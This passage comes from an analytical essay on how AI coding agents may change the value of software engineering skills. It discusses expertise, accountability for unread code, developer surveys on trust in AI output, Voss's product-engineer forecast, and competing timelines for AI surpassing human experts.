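This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that people who know more about a task succeed more often with Claude Code. But expertise can still help the person who has it while giving them less of an advantage over everyone else. The kind of expertise also matters. Models have learned how card payments work from articles and technical manuals, but those sources don't explain why one company always pays a certain supplier late. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that as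 agents take on more complex tasks, more of the decisions will be specific to an organisation or depend on information that only one person has.

Knowledge of how one workplace operates is safer from AI, but it is a poor basis for a career. A payments engineer could take their expertise to any finance company, while a practice manager's knowledge of which rules the receptionists ignore is useful to only one clinic.

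The account is more credible than most because the writer has nothing to gain from it, but it is anonymous, so nobody can check it. It probably understates what the engineer still contributed. Someone who knows payments may steer a model away from a bad design without thinking of that as expertise. To find out how much that knowledge mattered, the company would have to give the same job to a senior engineer who knew nothing about payments.

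The engineer's one remaining advantage over agents is in code quality and architecture, because agents still duplicate code and make the parts of a program too dependent on each other. The engineer adds, "Except that nobody cares anymore". People could therefore remain better than AI at design without earning more for it, because employers are content with messier code. Later models wouldn't need taste to satisfy those employers.

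### Whether the accountable person must understand the code

In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) disputes both the claim that coding is solved and the idea that engineering is now about taste. Ewerlöf, a veteran developer who also builds products with language models, argues that writing code is the cheap part of software, and that most of the cost comes from keeping it reliable and secure once people depend on it. Ewerlöf also argues that somebody has to be accountable when a mistake can lose money or kill people. An AI can't be, because nobody can punish it, and a person can't take responsibility for something they don't understand.

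Ewerlöf accepts that people don't need to read the code of personal tools, prototypes or throwaway scripts whose results they can check. For other code, the effort they should put into understanding it depends on the risk: how many people a failure would affect, whether it would spread, and how soon someone would notice.

By most of these criteria, the code for the clinic's cancellation page needs little reading, because the page has few users and reception would soon hear if it broke. The exception is the rule about check-ups after surgery, because a patient who quietly cancels one could come to harm before anyone noticed. But the manager can have someone test that rule thoroughly without reading the rest of the code.

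The argument that whoever is accountable for software must understand its code is weaker, because organisations already answer for software whose code they have never read. Engineers can find out why a system failed, but the payments engineer's experience suggests that models can increasingly do this too. A person would still have to take the blame, since a model couldn't, but that person need not be an engineer.

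Ewerlöf also thinks coding will be one of the last areas that the current generation of language models takes over, because computers don't tolerate errors in logic. But he explains in the same essay that agents succeed by reading error messages and trying again, which is a good reason to expect coding to be one of the first.

### How developers have used chatbots for design

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a larger group in *Using LLMs in Software Design*. They collected 3,217 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 291 concerned software design and contained 376 separate tasks. The researchers also emailed a questionnaire to 1,130 people in June 2025 and received 65 usable responses.

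Developers asked for design knowledge in 32% of tasks, code that followed a given design in 30%, a design recommendation in 24%, and a check of their own design in 14%. Questions about design patterns, which are standard solutions to common problems, typically took two rounds of conversation. Questions about architecture typically took 11, and none ended after one. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because architecture depends more on the project's constraints, which the developer has to explain. That is plausible, but these chatbots often couldn't see the project's files, and a coding agent would now look up many of those constraints itself.

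The questionnaire didn't measure distrust directly, but it asked about limitations.

| Complaint | People who made it, out of 65 |
|---|---|
| Answers are too long | 32 |
| The code doesn't run | 28 |
| Uploading project files is difficult | 11 |
| Answers are poor when context is missing | 8 |

Others complained about invented content and the difficulty of stating requirements clearly. Coding agents have since dealt with much of this because they read the files themselves and run their code before they finish.

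Missing context is the rarest complaint in the table, but it may outlast the others. All eight people who mentioned it had more than five years' experience, although only 29 of the 65 did overall. Chance alone would produce that about once in 1,200 times, but a dataset with so many possible comparisons is likely to contain one or two striking patterns. If this pattern is real, experienced developers may be quicker to notice that a reasonable design doesn't suit their project.

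Twenty-two of the 65 said that the models of mid-2025 already helped them catch design flaws early, which is less comforting for people who rely on taste.

### What larger surveys find about trust and skills

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered its question about trust in AI.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
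| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that 87% of its survey respondents now have some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% a year earlier. The 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk work or only after checking, so part of the increase may come from a change in the question's wording, though trust may well have risen too.

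The most common answer is that developers trust agents' work when they can easily check it. They can check a refund rule by running a test, but they can't easily check that a module will be simple to extend next year. People may therefore keep distrusting agents' designs for some time after the designs become good, or stop checking them before they are good.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) also reports that 79% of people learning something new are learning AI skills and 52% are learning coding skills. For a specific answer about their work, 72% turn to colleagues, 63% to the code and 60% to documentation. Stack Overflow has an interest in this result because it sells companies a system for storing that kind of knowledge. Still, the result fits the idea that much of what an agent needs is in people's heads.

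The software company Sonar asked more directly which skills will matter most. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 developers who answered in October 2025, and most chose more than one skill.

| Skill | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Reviewing and validating AI-written code | 47% |
| Prompting AI tools efficiently | 42% |
| Turning domain knowledge into requirements | 27% |
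| Designing complex systems | 25% |
| Creative problem-solving | 23% |
| Refactoring and debugging AI-written code | 16% |

Sonar sells tools for checking code, so the top answer suits its business. The twelve options also did not include deciding what to build, which limits what anyone can conclude from the results. The closest option was turning domain knowledge into requirements. Prompting came second when agents needed more help than they do now, so its rank may reflect the tools of 2025 more than what will matter in the future.

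Other groups reach different conclusions about whether reading code will matter. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) reports on two round-tables, in New York and Singapore, where researchers and practitioners thought that checking software was becoming more important as agents took over writing it. But in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that when they used AI, they broke problems into parts, used the debugger and read documentation less often. Their answers also suggested that they trusted AI-written code more than code written by people, which the researchers take as a sign that reading code is becoming less relevant too. Both groups could be right, because people can check software without reading its code.

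Developers may also exaggerate how much they check. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of European IT workers by the job board DevITJobs, which received 15,729 responses. In it, 59% said they always verify what AI produces, compared with 48% in Sonar's survey. At the company that doubled its output, however, human reviewers commented on only about a fifth of pull requests by April 2026. Developers there may have checked their own work before submitting it, but nobody recorded whether they did.

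In the DevITJobs survey, the share of developers who think AI could take their job within five years rose from 18% in 2024 to 21% in 2025 and 28% in 2026. Developers are more worried than they were, but they are poorly placed to know how fast AI will improve.

### Voss's product engineers

Laurie Voss tries to look ten years ahead in *We are all Product Engineers now*, and sorts the work by how soon agents will do it:

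- Writing code has already gone.
- Reviewing and maintaining code will go soon.
- Releasing software and scaling it up for more users will go next.
- Deciding what to build, defining what counts as good, and making software delightful are "possibly safe".

Voss calls people who do the last group of tasks "product engineers". Voss considers deciding what to build the most durable task and delight the least certain to last.

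Voss assumes that agents will take over the whole development cycle, based on the trend in their test scores. The best scores on tests of fixing real bugs rose from roughly 50% to roughly 95% in two years. The best scores on harder replacement tests are now around 59%, and Voss expects them to follow the same path. Voss also assumes that demand for software has no practical limit, citing the poor websites of dentists, schools and government departments, which can't afford better ones. Voss argues that developers wouldn't be so well paid if demand weren't practically infinite. But high pay shows only that developers were scarce at past prices. If agents make the work plentiful, pay could fall even if demand is enormous.

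Voss is also inconsistent about what agents will learn. Voss calls their weakness at testing and releasing software temporary, but deciding what to build seems safe to Voss, partly because Voss hasn't seen anyone try to automate it. But people have started trying. SWE-Clar, published a few weeks after the essay, tested agents that interview clients about what they want, and the best agent learned most of it.

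Voss argues more convincingly that nobody can know what is good without asking a human. That is true of the clinic's free slot, but the human an agent would have to ask is the client, so this is a reason to keep the client's role, not the product engineer's.

### Dates for AI that replaces experts

Voss's forecast also relies on a third assumption, that for most of the ten years AI will remain worse than people at finding out what customers want. Several forecasters have given relevant dates. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil gave his estimates the same month in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June, based on a panel polled in April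 and May. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting events.

| Forecaster | What AI would have to do | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, depending on the author |
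| Erdil | Beat any human expert, after AI research speeds itself up | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Automate all work | Median of 2040 |
| Institute's experts | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047 |

These dates make the disagreement look larger than it is, because they are for different milestones. AI could replace the best AI researchers years before it automates all work. Erdil and the AI Futures Project are closer on the probability that AI will beat every expert within about two years, with estimates of 20% and roughly 50%.

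The Institute's milestone is especially demanding because it covers every occupation that isn't mainly physical. AI could surpass the best software designers in 2030 and still miss the milestone for decades if it lagged in one other profession. The Institute's medians are also conditional on the milestone being reached this century. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of that, and whose median is 2050 if it happens, gives only a 40% chance of reaching the milestone by 2050.

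The shortest forecast matters most for taste. AI that replaced the best researchers would have to choose good experiments, and TasteVal suggests current models are already good at this. Such AI would probably also design software very well. If AI also beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, it would presumably interview clients better than a product engineer does, and the jobs Voss calls "possibly safe" would last about a year.

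The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is relevant because faster research would bring better models sooner, but one laboratory is a narrow basis for such a confident date. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029. Since the forecast changed so much in one update, it could change again, in either direction.

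### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

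This is a good reason to think the Institute's dates are too late. Its panel included superforecasters, who had some of the worst results, and the panel answered before the advances of the summer and autumn. It is a weaker reason to move the AI Futures Project's dates even earlier, because the Project has already adjusted to those advances and is now at least as optimistic as many company leaders.

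Todd's results are limited because the forecasts covered a single period of rapid progress, so many of the errors probably have the same cause and don't count as separate failures. Mathematics is also one of the easier subjects to train AI on, so people who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may not have underestimated its progress in deciding what a client should build.

The scoring also doesn't provide a rule for correcting a long-range date. If progress were twice as fast as the Institute's experts assumed, the 24 years they expected from 2026 would shrink to 12, and their median would move from 2050 to 2038. An error of the kind Todd found could therefore bring their date close to Erdil's, but to match the AI Futures Project's date of 2028, progress would have to be 12 times as fast as they assumed.
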